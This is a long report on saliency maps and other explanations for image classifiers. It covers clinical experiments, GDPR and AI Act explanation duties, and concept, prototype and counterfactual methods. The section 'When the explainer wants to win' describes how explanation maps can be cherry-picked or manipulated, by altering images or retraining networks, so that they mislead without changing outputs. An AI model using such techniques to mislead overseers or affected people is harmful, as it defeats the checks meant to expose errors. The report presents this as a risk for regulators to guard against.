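### Accurate and biased predictions

Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires comparing doctors who see them with doctors who don't. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

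Everyone saw two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They also saw six cases with a model's predictions. Three of these came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. A random half of the participants saw image-based explanations with the predictions. These are the changes in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points:

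| What participants saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and explanation | +4.4 | −9.1 |

Results were slightly better with explanations in both columns. With the standard model the advantage was 1.5 points, but the margins of error for the two groups overlap widely (0.5 to 5.2 points without explanations and 2.0 to 6.9 with them), so the difference could easily be chance.

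The biased model is the more important test because regulators had recommended explanations as a protection against model errors. The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but it makes it unlikely that explanations would recover most of the lost points.

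Most of these participants were not specialists in reading X-rays. To use a map as a warning, they would have had to know where signs of heart failure should appear, notice that the colour was somewhere else, and trust their own judgment over the model's prediction. Radiologists might be better at spotting misplaced colour, but they too would need to be willing to overrule the model.

### Boxes drawn by radiologists

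An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024 did include radiologists, who made up 132 of the 220 American doctors taking part. The rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system, which was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The other saw global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

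When the advice was correct, doctors with boxes made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those with comparison X-rays. The doctors with boxes also spent less time on the advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison X-rays. That difference was not significant, but the experiment had relatively few cases with wrong advice.

The researchers also measured how quickly doctors moved towards the advice, which they called "simple trust". Simple trust was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. Boxes may therefore save time and prevent doctors from dismissing good advice, but they may also make doctors less likely to check bad advice. The doctors did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful.

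The experiment is good evidence that marking a place on an image can help doctors more than showing them an example. It is weaker evidence for saliency maps, because radiologists drew the boxes by hand to imitate a very good system. Real Grad-CAM maps are often much larger than the finding and sometimes miss it. Also, no group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the accuracy was due to the boxes.

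*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) suggests that the benefit of marking places on a scan may be limited. It compared three types of explanation for a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type, which marked places, helped readers verify individual lesions and spot local errors, but it gave them too little information to check how the system had worked out the stage.

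### A heat map before the diagnosis

In most experiments doctors see the map and the prediction together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) presented the map before the prediction. The participants were 40 radiographers, who take X-rays and in some hospitals also interpret them, and 54 radiography students. Each was assigned three examinations of an arm, hand or finger and said whether anything was wrong, first from the image alone, then after seeing a heat map, and finally after seeing the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

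These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Stage | All examinations | AI correct | AI wrong | Injury present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 52.2 | 49.2 | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| After the heat map | 52.8 | 49.2 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| After the AI's diagnosis | 60.6 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 70.3 |

The heat map made almost no difference overall. When the AI was right, all the improvement came after people saw the diagnosis. When there was an injury, accuracy fell after people saw the heat map, and Rainey and colleagues report that the fall was statistically significant. Their test weighted students and radiographers equally, so the fall is larger than in the table, from about 66% to 58%. Students accounted for most of the fall, dropping from 63% to 51%, while qualified radiographers dropped from 68% to 65%.

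Students also said they had changed their minds more often than radiographers did, after 23.5% of the heat maps compared with 14.3%. After they saw the AI's diagnosis, the figures were 32.7% for students and 19.3% for radiographers.

The experiment has serious limits as a test of heat maps. Rainey and colleagues deliberately chose an AI that did badly on these images. It was right about 12 of the 21 examinations, and a program that always answered "normal" would have done equally well, because 12 of the 21 showed no injury. Heat maps are also hard to interpret without the AI's answer, because colour on a wrist doesn't show whether the AI classified it as broken. And 40 of the 94 participants looked at the X-rays on a phone. The results still show that a heat map can lead people to abandon a correct answer, particularly people with little experience.

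### From 96.7% to 99.9%

The most favourable result comes from the lung CT study. Three board-certified radiologists assessed the 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Nady and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and reading time fell by about a quarter. Those accuracy figures correspond to about 30 errors without the maps and one with them. If the maps caused this improvement, it would be a very strong argument for using them.

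But the design leaves several other explanations open. The radiologists always read the images without maps first. A second look at the same image can be faster and more accurate even without a map, and the paper doesn't report a break between the readings to let them forget the images. Starting half of the readings with the maps would have balanced out this effect, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

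The study also had no stage in which the radiologists saw the network's answer without a map. Different versions of the network classified 99.5% and 99.9% of the test images correctly. If the maps revealed the network's answer, a radiologist could have copied it and scored about as well as the radiologists did with Grad-CAM. The improvement could then be due to the network's accurate predictions, which the maps only conveyed.

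The test was also smaller than it looks, because its 912 images come from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. A radiologist who recognises a tumour in one slice can often recognise it in the next, so the images are not 912 independent tests. And with only three readers, the result may not hold for other radiologists.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment that included the stage missing here. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but the further gain from the map was not significant. That gain amounts to one extra correct answer for every five surgeons across all 25 scans.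 This experiment also used a fixed order, which should have favoured the map, because the surgeons had already looked at each scan twice before they saw the map.

Nearly all of the six-point gain between the first and last stages came from the prediction. If the researchers had compared only those two stages, they might have credited the gain to explainable AI.

*Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024) mentions another favourable result, from a tuberculosis study in which ten of 13 physicians (77%) diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately with visual explanations than without them. The figure doesn't show how much they improved. In Ihongbe and colleagues' own study, medical professionals rated Grad-CAM higher than LIME for coherence and trust, but had doubts about its usefulness in the clinic. The study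 did not test whether either method led to better diagnoses.

### What the reviews add

Reviews of the wider literature don't show a consistent benefit either. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. The review covers all kinds of medical decisions, not just those based on images, and these counts don't account for the studies' size or quality.

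Study quality is a particular problem. The systematic review that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 studies and found that radiologists or other experts had not evaluated most of the heat maps, though this review is short and its methods are modest.

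Explanations raise clinicians' trust more easily than their accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024) reviews 13 studies, and in four of the seven on imaging, explanations were associated with higher trust. The review also mentions cases in which explanations of wrong advice lowered trust, as a good explanation should. This didn't happen reliably enough to protect the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues from wrong advice.

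### Explanation or validation?

Some researchers think that people in medicine should ask for better evidence that AI systems work instead of explanations of individual predictions. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, in an article on the "false hope" of current explanation methods. They said that a heat map shows which part of an image mattered to a model's prediction but leaves the doctor to guess what mattered there, and that people tend to guess in the model's favour. They recommended testing systems thoroughly, both on data from the hospital where developers built them and on data from elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use. They still thought explanation methods could help developers examine their models.

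Supporters of this view often compare AI with drugs. Aspirin had been on sale for about 70 years before researchers explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Doctors could prescribe it responsibly in the meantime because they had evidence of what it did.

One reply is that a classifier is less stable than a drug. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can make it less accurate, and a trial that ended last year won't reveal this. Testing at a second hospital can also miss a shortcut that works in both places, as DeGrave and colleagues warned about their COVID-19 networks. Explanations might catch some of these faults. This is a good argument for giving maps to the people who maintain the system, who can collect many of them and test a suspicion by editing images, but a weaker one for showing a single map to a doctor with a patient waiting.

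Another reply is that validation gives averages, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. A system that is right 95% of the time may be wrong about that patient, and the doctor needs some way to tell. This is why radiologists asked for confidence scores and information about known weaknesses as well as heat maps. But a map helps with this only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong, and doctors notice the difference and act on it. The trial with the biased model tested roughly this and found no significant protection against wrong predictions.

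The case for validation is stronger on this evidence, but testing the classifier alone is not enough. The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy because they followed it, and a test of the model alone could not have measured how much they would follow it. A map can also change what doctors do with an accurate prediction, for better or worse. Hospitals therefore need trials that compare doctors who see both the predictions and the maps with doctors who see only the predictions.

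## Would a saliency map meet a legal duty to explain?

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that software made or helped to make about them. Other European rules require companies to explain their systems to the organisations that use them. None of these rules mentions saliency maps, so whether a map is enough depends on what explanation each rule requires and who must be able to use it.

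Two laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and it places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Its strictest duties concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk. This is how the duties apply to software that picks people out by their faces and software that helps diagnose disease from images:

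| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | Face identification | Diagnostic imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | The person the data concern | If the decision is automated | If the decision is automated |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | From December 2027 | From August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, with the deployer | Staff who oversee the system | From December 2027 | From August 2028 |
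| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | Yes, but the starting date is unclear | Not normally |

### The right to "meaningful information"

When software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires the controller to give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people do have that right.

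The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court said that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because people can't easily understand them. But a company must still explain its system, even if the system is complex.

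Suppose a bank's software classifies the photo of a customer's identity card as a forgery and rejects her application for an account. The bank sends her a heat map with red over one corner of the card. The map is concise, and the GDPR's introductory text encourages visual aids where they are appropriate. It also shows her roughly which part of her data mattered. But she still doesn't know what about that corner led to the forgery classification, or how the bank turned the classifier's score into a refusal, so the decision is hard for her to contest.

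The word "actually" in the ruling also matters for maps. Dun & Bradstreet's information didn't match the profile that had led to the refusal, and the Court said the company would have to explain the difference if the Austrian court confirmed it. By the same reasoning, a clear and plausible map would not satisfy the GDPR if it misrepresented what the classifier computed. The law seems to require faithfulness, though it doesn't use the term.

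The Court also said that, in a credit case like this one, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. It didn't say that every explanation must take this form. The bank's applicant might be told, for example, "without the reflection on the card, the software would have accepted the photo", and she could then take another photo.

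Most saliency maps don't contain this information. An input gradient describes the effect of changes that may be far too small to alter the answer, and the shares in an integrated gradients or SHAP map don't show her what to change. Occlusion comes closer, but it measures the effect of covering a corner rather than removing a reflection from it, and a bank would be unlikely to accept a card with a corner covered. A counterfactual explanation, which shows a changed image that gets a different answer, fits the Court's suggestion better.

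Companies often say that they can't explain more without giving away trade secrets. The Court ruled that they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't have a law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria did. A bank therefore couldn't offer only a heat map just because its classifier is secret.

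The right covers only automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. So a company can't always avoid the duty by having an employee give the final approval. But if a radiologist studies an X-ray, considers the AI's suggestion and makes her own diagnosis, her patient would probably have no right to an explanation under this article.

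### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. If the system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that ability, so they would have to describe a built-in heat map. A provider couldn't meet the rest of Article 13 with maps, because a map describes one image and most of the article concerns the system as a whole. Most of what the Thai radiologists asked for was also information about the whole system.

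Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. It mentions interpretation tools that may help, and a saliency map could reasonably count as one. But overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations didn't significantly protect clinicians from a biased model, and doctors in the *Radiology* experiment followed advice more quickly when they saw boxes, even if the advice was wrong. A provider who offers maps as a safeguard should therefore have to show that they help people catch mistakes, and a hospital can't assume that displaying them is enough.

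Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the provider has to give the deployer the information it needs, but doesn't have to answer requests from the public.

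Article 86 doesn't normally cover medical devices. It applies to nearly all the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification and software for sorting emergency patients by urgency. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it already needs a safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I instead. A patient whose scan a classifier misread would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Her doctor's involvement usually rules out the GDPR's right as well, although national medical law might entitle her to an explanation.

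Article 86 does not cover every use of face recognition. The Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), distinguish identification, which compares a face with a database of many people, from verification, which compares it with one earlier picture of the same person. Annex III excludes systems intended only for verification, such as the one that unlocks a phone.

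### Did the 2026 changes postpone Article 86?

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, this delay and slow preparations in member states had made the rules more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Gibson Dunn, *EU AI Act omnibus agreement*, 2026).

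The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Articles 13 and 14 are in those sections, but Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). On a plain reading, Article 86 was therefore not postponed and has applied since that date.

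The right to an explanation in Article 86 may not apply yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed Article 6, the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. Someone asking for an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The deployer's argument seems slightly stronger, but only a court can settle the question. Even if the right does apply now, deployers may find it hard to answer requests before providers have to give them the information required by Article 13.

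The Omnibus also makes it less certain how much of Articles 13 and 14 will apply to medical devices. The amended Act lets the Commission limit these articles where the law on a particular product already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

### Medical devices in the United States and Britain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats explanation as part of the information that comes with a product. In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on the transparency of medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. A draft guidance of January 2025 recommends what to include in applications and labels, and gives an example of a model card, a short standard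 description of a model and its limits. Both documents are recommendations, and neither gives patients a right to an explanation of an individual result.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2026), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA, proposes four criteria for judging heat maps. A good explanation should stay similar when the image changes only slightly, mark the places that experts consider relevant, match what the model computes, and help people do their task better. The paper is research and not official guidance, but its tests show why a manufacturer should check each criterion separately. The researchers made maps for a network that detects lesions in mammograms, using 150 artificial images, half of which contained a lesion. Maps from two methods related to Grad-CAM changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the simulated X-ray dose or rotated the image, although the network's accuracy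 stayed stable. One method's maps also matched the lesions significantly better than the other's.

The UK is still working out its rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, published 44 recommendations in September, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October (Gowling WLG, in *AI In Healthcare* (2026)). Manufacturers may have to provide model cards and labels, and keep them up to date, so that users know what a product is for, how well it works and where it fails (Mills & Reeve, *AI In Healthcare* (2026)). The government has also promised to tell patients when AI is used in their care.

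None of this has changed the law yet, as Burges Salmon notes in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The British regulator plans to publish draft guidance on updates to AI devices by December 2026 and a fuller timetable by spring 2027. The measures that these law firms describe mostly concern products and their use over time, and a heat map of one scan would contribute little to them. But Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, reports that people who responded to the commission's call for evidence considered transparency and explainability essential, while health professionals worried about relying too much on AI.

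### A wrong match

Consider a shop in the EU that compares customers' faces with photographs of people it has banned. A network $g$ turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software measures how similar the list for a customer's picture $x$ is to the list for each stored photograph $y$:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{g(x)\cdot g(y)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(y)\|}$$

If the highest similarity reaches a threshold, the software alerts a guard. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, and a woman who has never been in the shop before scores 0.63 against a photograph of someone else. The guard makes her leave and the shop bans her. When she asks why, the shop sends her a picture of her own face with red over the eyes and nose.

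An attribution method can explain the software's similarity score in much the same way as an ordinary classifier's output, even though the software doesn't choose between fixed classes. At best, the map shows which parts of the customer's face raised the score. She can't tell from this that the match was wrong, because a correct match could easily produce red over the eyes and nose too. The map doesn't show the other person's face, the score, the threshold, or the differences between the two faces. If the banned woman has a mole on her cheek and the customer doesn't, that could be the best evidence of a mistake, but a map of what made the faces similar may leave the cheek blank.

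She also needs to know how often the alerts are wrong. If 10,000 people who aren't on the list visit each week and the software wrongly flags one in 5,000 of them, it will raise two false alerts a week. If it also correctly flags one banned person that week, two out of three alerts are wrong, even though the software is right about nearly everyone who walks in. A customer who knows this has a good reason to demand a second look.

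Under the GDPR, the shop would first have to establish whether the decision was automated. If the guard follows every alert without comparing the faces, it probably was. The GDPR gives special protection to data that identify people by their faces, and allows automated decisions based on them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The customer may therefore have a stronger complaint about the use of face recognition than about the explanation. If she asks for an explanation, the shop should tell her that it compared her face with a list, how close the match was and what the threshold was. It could also tell her that a second picture, taken in better light, scored only 0.45. The banned woman's photograph is someone else's personal data, so an authority or court might have to decide whether the customer can see it.

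Article 13 would give her nothing directly, because the provider owes that information to the shop. But if the instructions warn that the software makes more mistakes in poor light, the shop can't easily claim it had no reason to doubt the match.

For this type of system, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. They need to see the two photographs side by side, and a heat map could make their check worse by drawing their eyes to the features that look alike. Article 86 would require the shop to explain how it used the match and why it decided on a ban. That would take a few plain sentences, with or without a map.

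If the police had arrested her, a separate EU directive on police data would apply instead of the GDPR. National or EU law can also exempt the police from the two-person check and create exceptions to Article 86. In either case, checking her identity card might be the quickest way to correct the mistake, and it requires no explanation of the network.

### When the explainer wants to win

The customer wants the explanation to show whether the shop made a mistake, while the shop wants it to persuade her to accept the ban. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations computed after training don't work when interests conflict in this way. A developer debugging her own classifier has good reason to choose an informative method, but a company defending a decision has a reason to choose whichever method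 makes the decision look best.

Their argument depends on the fact that a complex model usually has no single correct explanation. Different methods give different explanations, and so do different settings of the same method. The company can try several, send the most convincing map and truthfully say that it used a well-known technique. The customer can't show that the map is wrong, because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with, and she usually has no access to the model. With access, she could test the model directly and would hardly need the company's explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that when the two sides have opposing interests, such explanations can't deliver the transparency the law is meant to provide. Their experiments used tables of data, but image methods leave at least as much room for choice, since the user often has to pick a layer, a reference image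 or a way of dividing up the picture.

A company willing to cheat could go further. Berkouk and colleagues, from the French data protection authority's laboratory, describe an experiment in which researchers altered an image so slightly that nobody could see the difference. The network still gave the right answer, but the map highlighted the wrong pixels. The experiment comes from Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They chose the map they wanted, $h^*$, and searched for an altered image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that made this quantity small:

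$$\|h(x')-h^*\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the map and $f$ is the network's output. The first term moves the map towards the chosen one, the second keeps the output nearly the same, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The map can change while the output barely does because a network's gradient can differ sharply between two images that look identical and get almost the same scores.

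An inspector could catch this trick by making a map from the camera's original file. Changing the network itself would be harder to detect. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained image classifiers so that Grad-CAM and other methods highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, with little loss of accuracy. Anyone who ran standard Grad-CAM on the altered network would get the misleading map.

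These experiments show that tampering is possible, but they don't measure how often companies do it. Most companies probably have no need to tamper, since choosing a flattering method is easier and legal. A regulator could limit that choice by fixing the method and its settings in advance and requiring them for every decision. That would stop a company from switching methods for an awkward case, but the fixed method could still be a poor one. Berkouk and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on what counts as a valid explanation, which leaves regulators without an obvious method to prescribe.

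### Maps in the technical file

Supporters of maps can reply that nobody has to rely on a map alone. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, which authorities can ask to see. A provider could include maps in it, along with the network, the original images, the settings and test results. An inspector with all of this could make the maps again, try another method and edit the images to check what the classifier relies on. This answers much of the objection by Bordt and colleagues, because the inspector no longer has to trust the provider's choice.

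Maps could help an inspector in ways that they can't help the woman in the shop, because the inspector can sort through thousands of them and she sees only the one of her own face. If the maps often highlight the same corner of the frame, for example, the software may be responding to a camera's time stamp, much as the horse classifier responded to a source tag.

The file would also need to cover how far the maps can be trusted. Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard for this. It lists the method and software version, the intended audience, known failure cases, and results for each of their four criteria. They designed it for medical images, but most of it would suit face recognition too. The scorecard would make it harder to pass off an untested heat map as evidence, if the inspector checks the results.

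## Do other kinds of explanation come closer?

Even an accurate heat map leaves a birdwatcher to guess what the classifier saw in the red area. Several other kinds of explanation are meant to tell her more. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) sorts explanation methods into four families: attribution, concepts, counterfactual images and written text. Researchers have also developed prototype networks and contrastive explanations. Most of these address one of the seven questions that people ask about a classifier:

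| Kind of explanation | What the person sees | Question it is meant to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Named properties, with a number for each | What property did the classifier see there? |
| Prototypes | Parts of training photographs that resemble parts of this one | Which training examples does this look like? |
| Counterfactual images | An edited picture that gets another answer | What change would alter the answer? |
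| Contrastive explanations | Evidence that separates two classes | Why this class and not that one? |
| Written explanations | A few sentences | Any of the seven, in principle |

### Concepts

A concept is a property that people can recognise and usually name, such as "striped" or "yellow beak". Many concept methods assume that a network represents each property as a direction in its internal description of an image. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses such directions to add names to saliency maps.

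Their method starts with a list of likely properties for each class, written by the language model GPT-4o. A segmentation program looks for these properties in photographs, and the method drops those that rarely appear. For "yellow beak", it then collects 100 image segments that show a yellow beak and 100 that show other properties. It runs them all through the classifier up to a late layer and averages the results for each group. The direction for concept $k$ is the difference between the two averages:

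$$v_k=\mu_k^+-\mu_k^-$$

The map for a concept works much like Grad-CAM, with numbers from $v_k$ in place of the gradient weights. It is high where the network's filters respond as they do to yellow beaks. The method then blanks out that area and measures the relative fall in the class's probability:

$$w_k^c=\frac{p_c(x)-p_c(x\text{ without }k)}{p_c(x)}$$

If the probability of "hornbill" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, "yellow beak" gets a weight of about 0.67. The final map uses these weights and LRP to combine the concept maps.

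But blanking out the beak removes its shape and size as well as its colour. So the 0.67 measures the importance of the whole area, and the word "yellow" comes from GPT-4o's list. Someone would have to recolour the beak to find out whether yellow mattered. The list can also leave out the most important feature. A language model is unlikely to suggest "source tag in the lower left corner" as a property of horses, and the method favours properties that are on the object.

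ConEx did better than ordinary maps on automatic tests. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its deletion score was 8.5, compared with 9.5 for the next best method and 12.7 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Elisha and his colleagues also surveyed 58 people, who saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of examples matched it. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, and 58% and 34% with two older concept methods. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

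People agreed less when they described the concepts in their own words. The average similarity between descriptions was 0.52 for the same concept and 0.28 for different ones, so two people can give the same examples different names. The survey tested only whether people recognised the concepts, not whether they could predict the classifier's answers.

Treating a concept as a direction also has limits. *Rethinking deep vision interpretability*, a short account of a talk by Thomas Fel, reports that pushing a network's internal description along such a direction changes the output as expected at first but eventually stops working.

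### Prototypes

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, so the explanation is built into the classifier. The original version, ProtoPNet, dates from 2019. It turns a photograph into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers $z$. A prototype $p$ is a list of the same length, copied from a cell of a training photograph so that people can look at the matching patch. The similarity between them is

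$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\|z-p\|+1}{\|z-p\|+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. The similarity is highest when the two lists are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The network keeps the best match for each prototype and adds up these scores, with weights, to get a score for each class.

Those similarity scores determine the answer, an advantage over post hoc explanations. But two patches with similar numbers don't necessarily look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, altered photographs of birds so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. The network still named the right species, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the real head had received.

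Their other experiment shows a more worrying problem, because it could happen by accident. They saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The network's matches looked sensible on compressed photographs of these species, but the similarity scores fell sharply on the uncompressed versions, which looked almost the same. The network had partly learned to recognise traces of compression, but someone who saw a head matched with a head would have no reason to suspect this.

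In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks and found that a match still doesn't show whether the network compared colour, shape or texture. One newer design, LucidPPN, shows the role of colour but not of shape or texture. Prototypes can also represent irrelevant background, and *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* gives an example.

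Most of the Merlin users liked prototypes best, but they saw mock-ups, which couldn't show how people would react to a real network whose matches made no sense to them.

### Counterfactual images

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, made counterfactual images with an invertible network, which can turn its internal description of an image back into a picture. The network $\varphi$ converts the image $x$ into a description $z=\varphi(x)$, and the score is a weighted sum, $f(x)=w^{T}z+b$. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the description therefore changes the score by a known amount, and reversing the network shows what the change looks like:

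$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w),\qquad f(\tilde x)-f(x)=\alpha\,w^{T}w$$

A row of pictures with increasing values of $\alpha$ shows one class gradually turning into the other. The changes come from the classifier itself, because the method uses no separate image generator.

Ordinary classifiers are not invertible, and a search for the smallest change that alters their answer often finds one that people can't see. Many recent methods therefore use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures, to keep the changes visible and plausible. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution methods to choose which region to edit, so a saliency map can also help produce a counterfactual.

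One image may have several good counterfactuals. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), a classifier changed its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" when the paper's method darkened a person's hair, and also when it added a beard. The classifier was probably using a shortcut, because a beard has nothing to do with hair colour. A user who saw only the picture with darker hair would think the classifier worked properly.

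A counterfactual can also change several things at once, and realism makes this hard to avoid. An edit that makes a person look older may change the skin, the hair and the shape of the face, because they tend to change together. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) shows several pictures that all satisfy the instruction to make the same person "not young". In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) let users switch named concepts on and off, but their method also preserves the correlations between features, which makes the pictures more believable but makes it harder to tell which of the changes the classifier responded to.

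### A grid of pictures and answers

Sixt and his colleagues compared concepts and counterfactuals with something much simpler. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, and trained a network to tell them apart. The animals differed mainly in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape correlate partly with the class, but not background or posture.

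Each participant saw one type of explanation. The simple one was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy according to the network's score. The others were rows of counterfactuals or sets of example pictures with automatically discovered concepts highlighted. Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would score 50:

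| Explanation | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of pictures and answers | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Concepts | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals did help people notice the legs and the colour, the two attributes that most influenced the network's output. But they misled some people about the background, which changed very slightly from picture to picture. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

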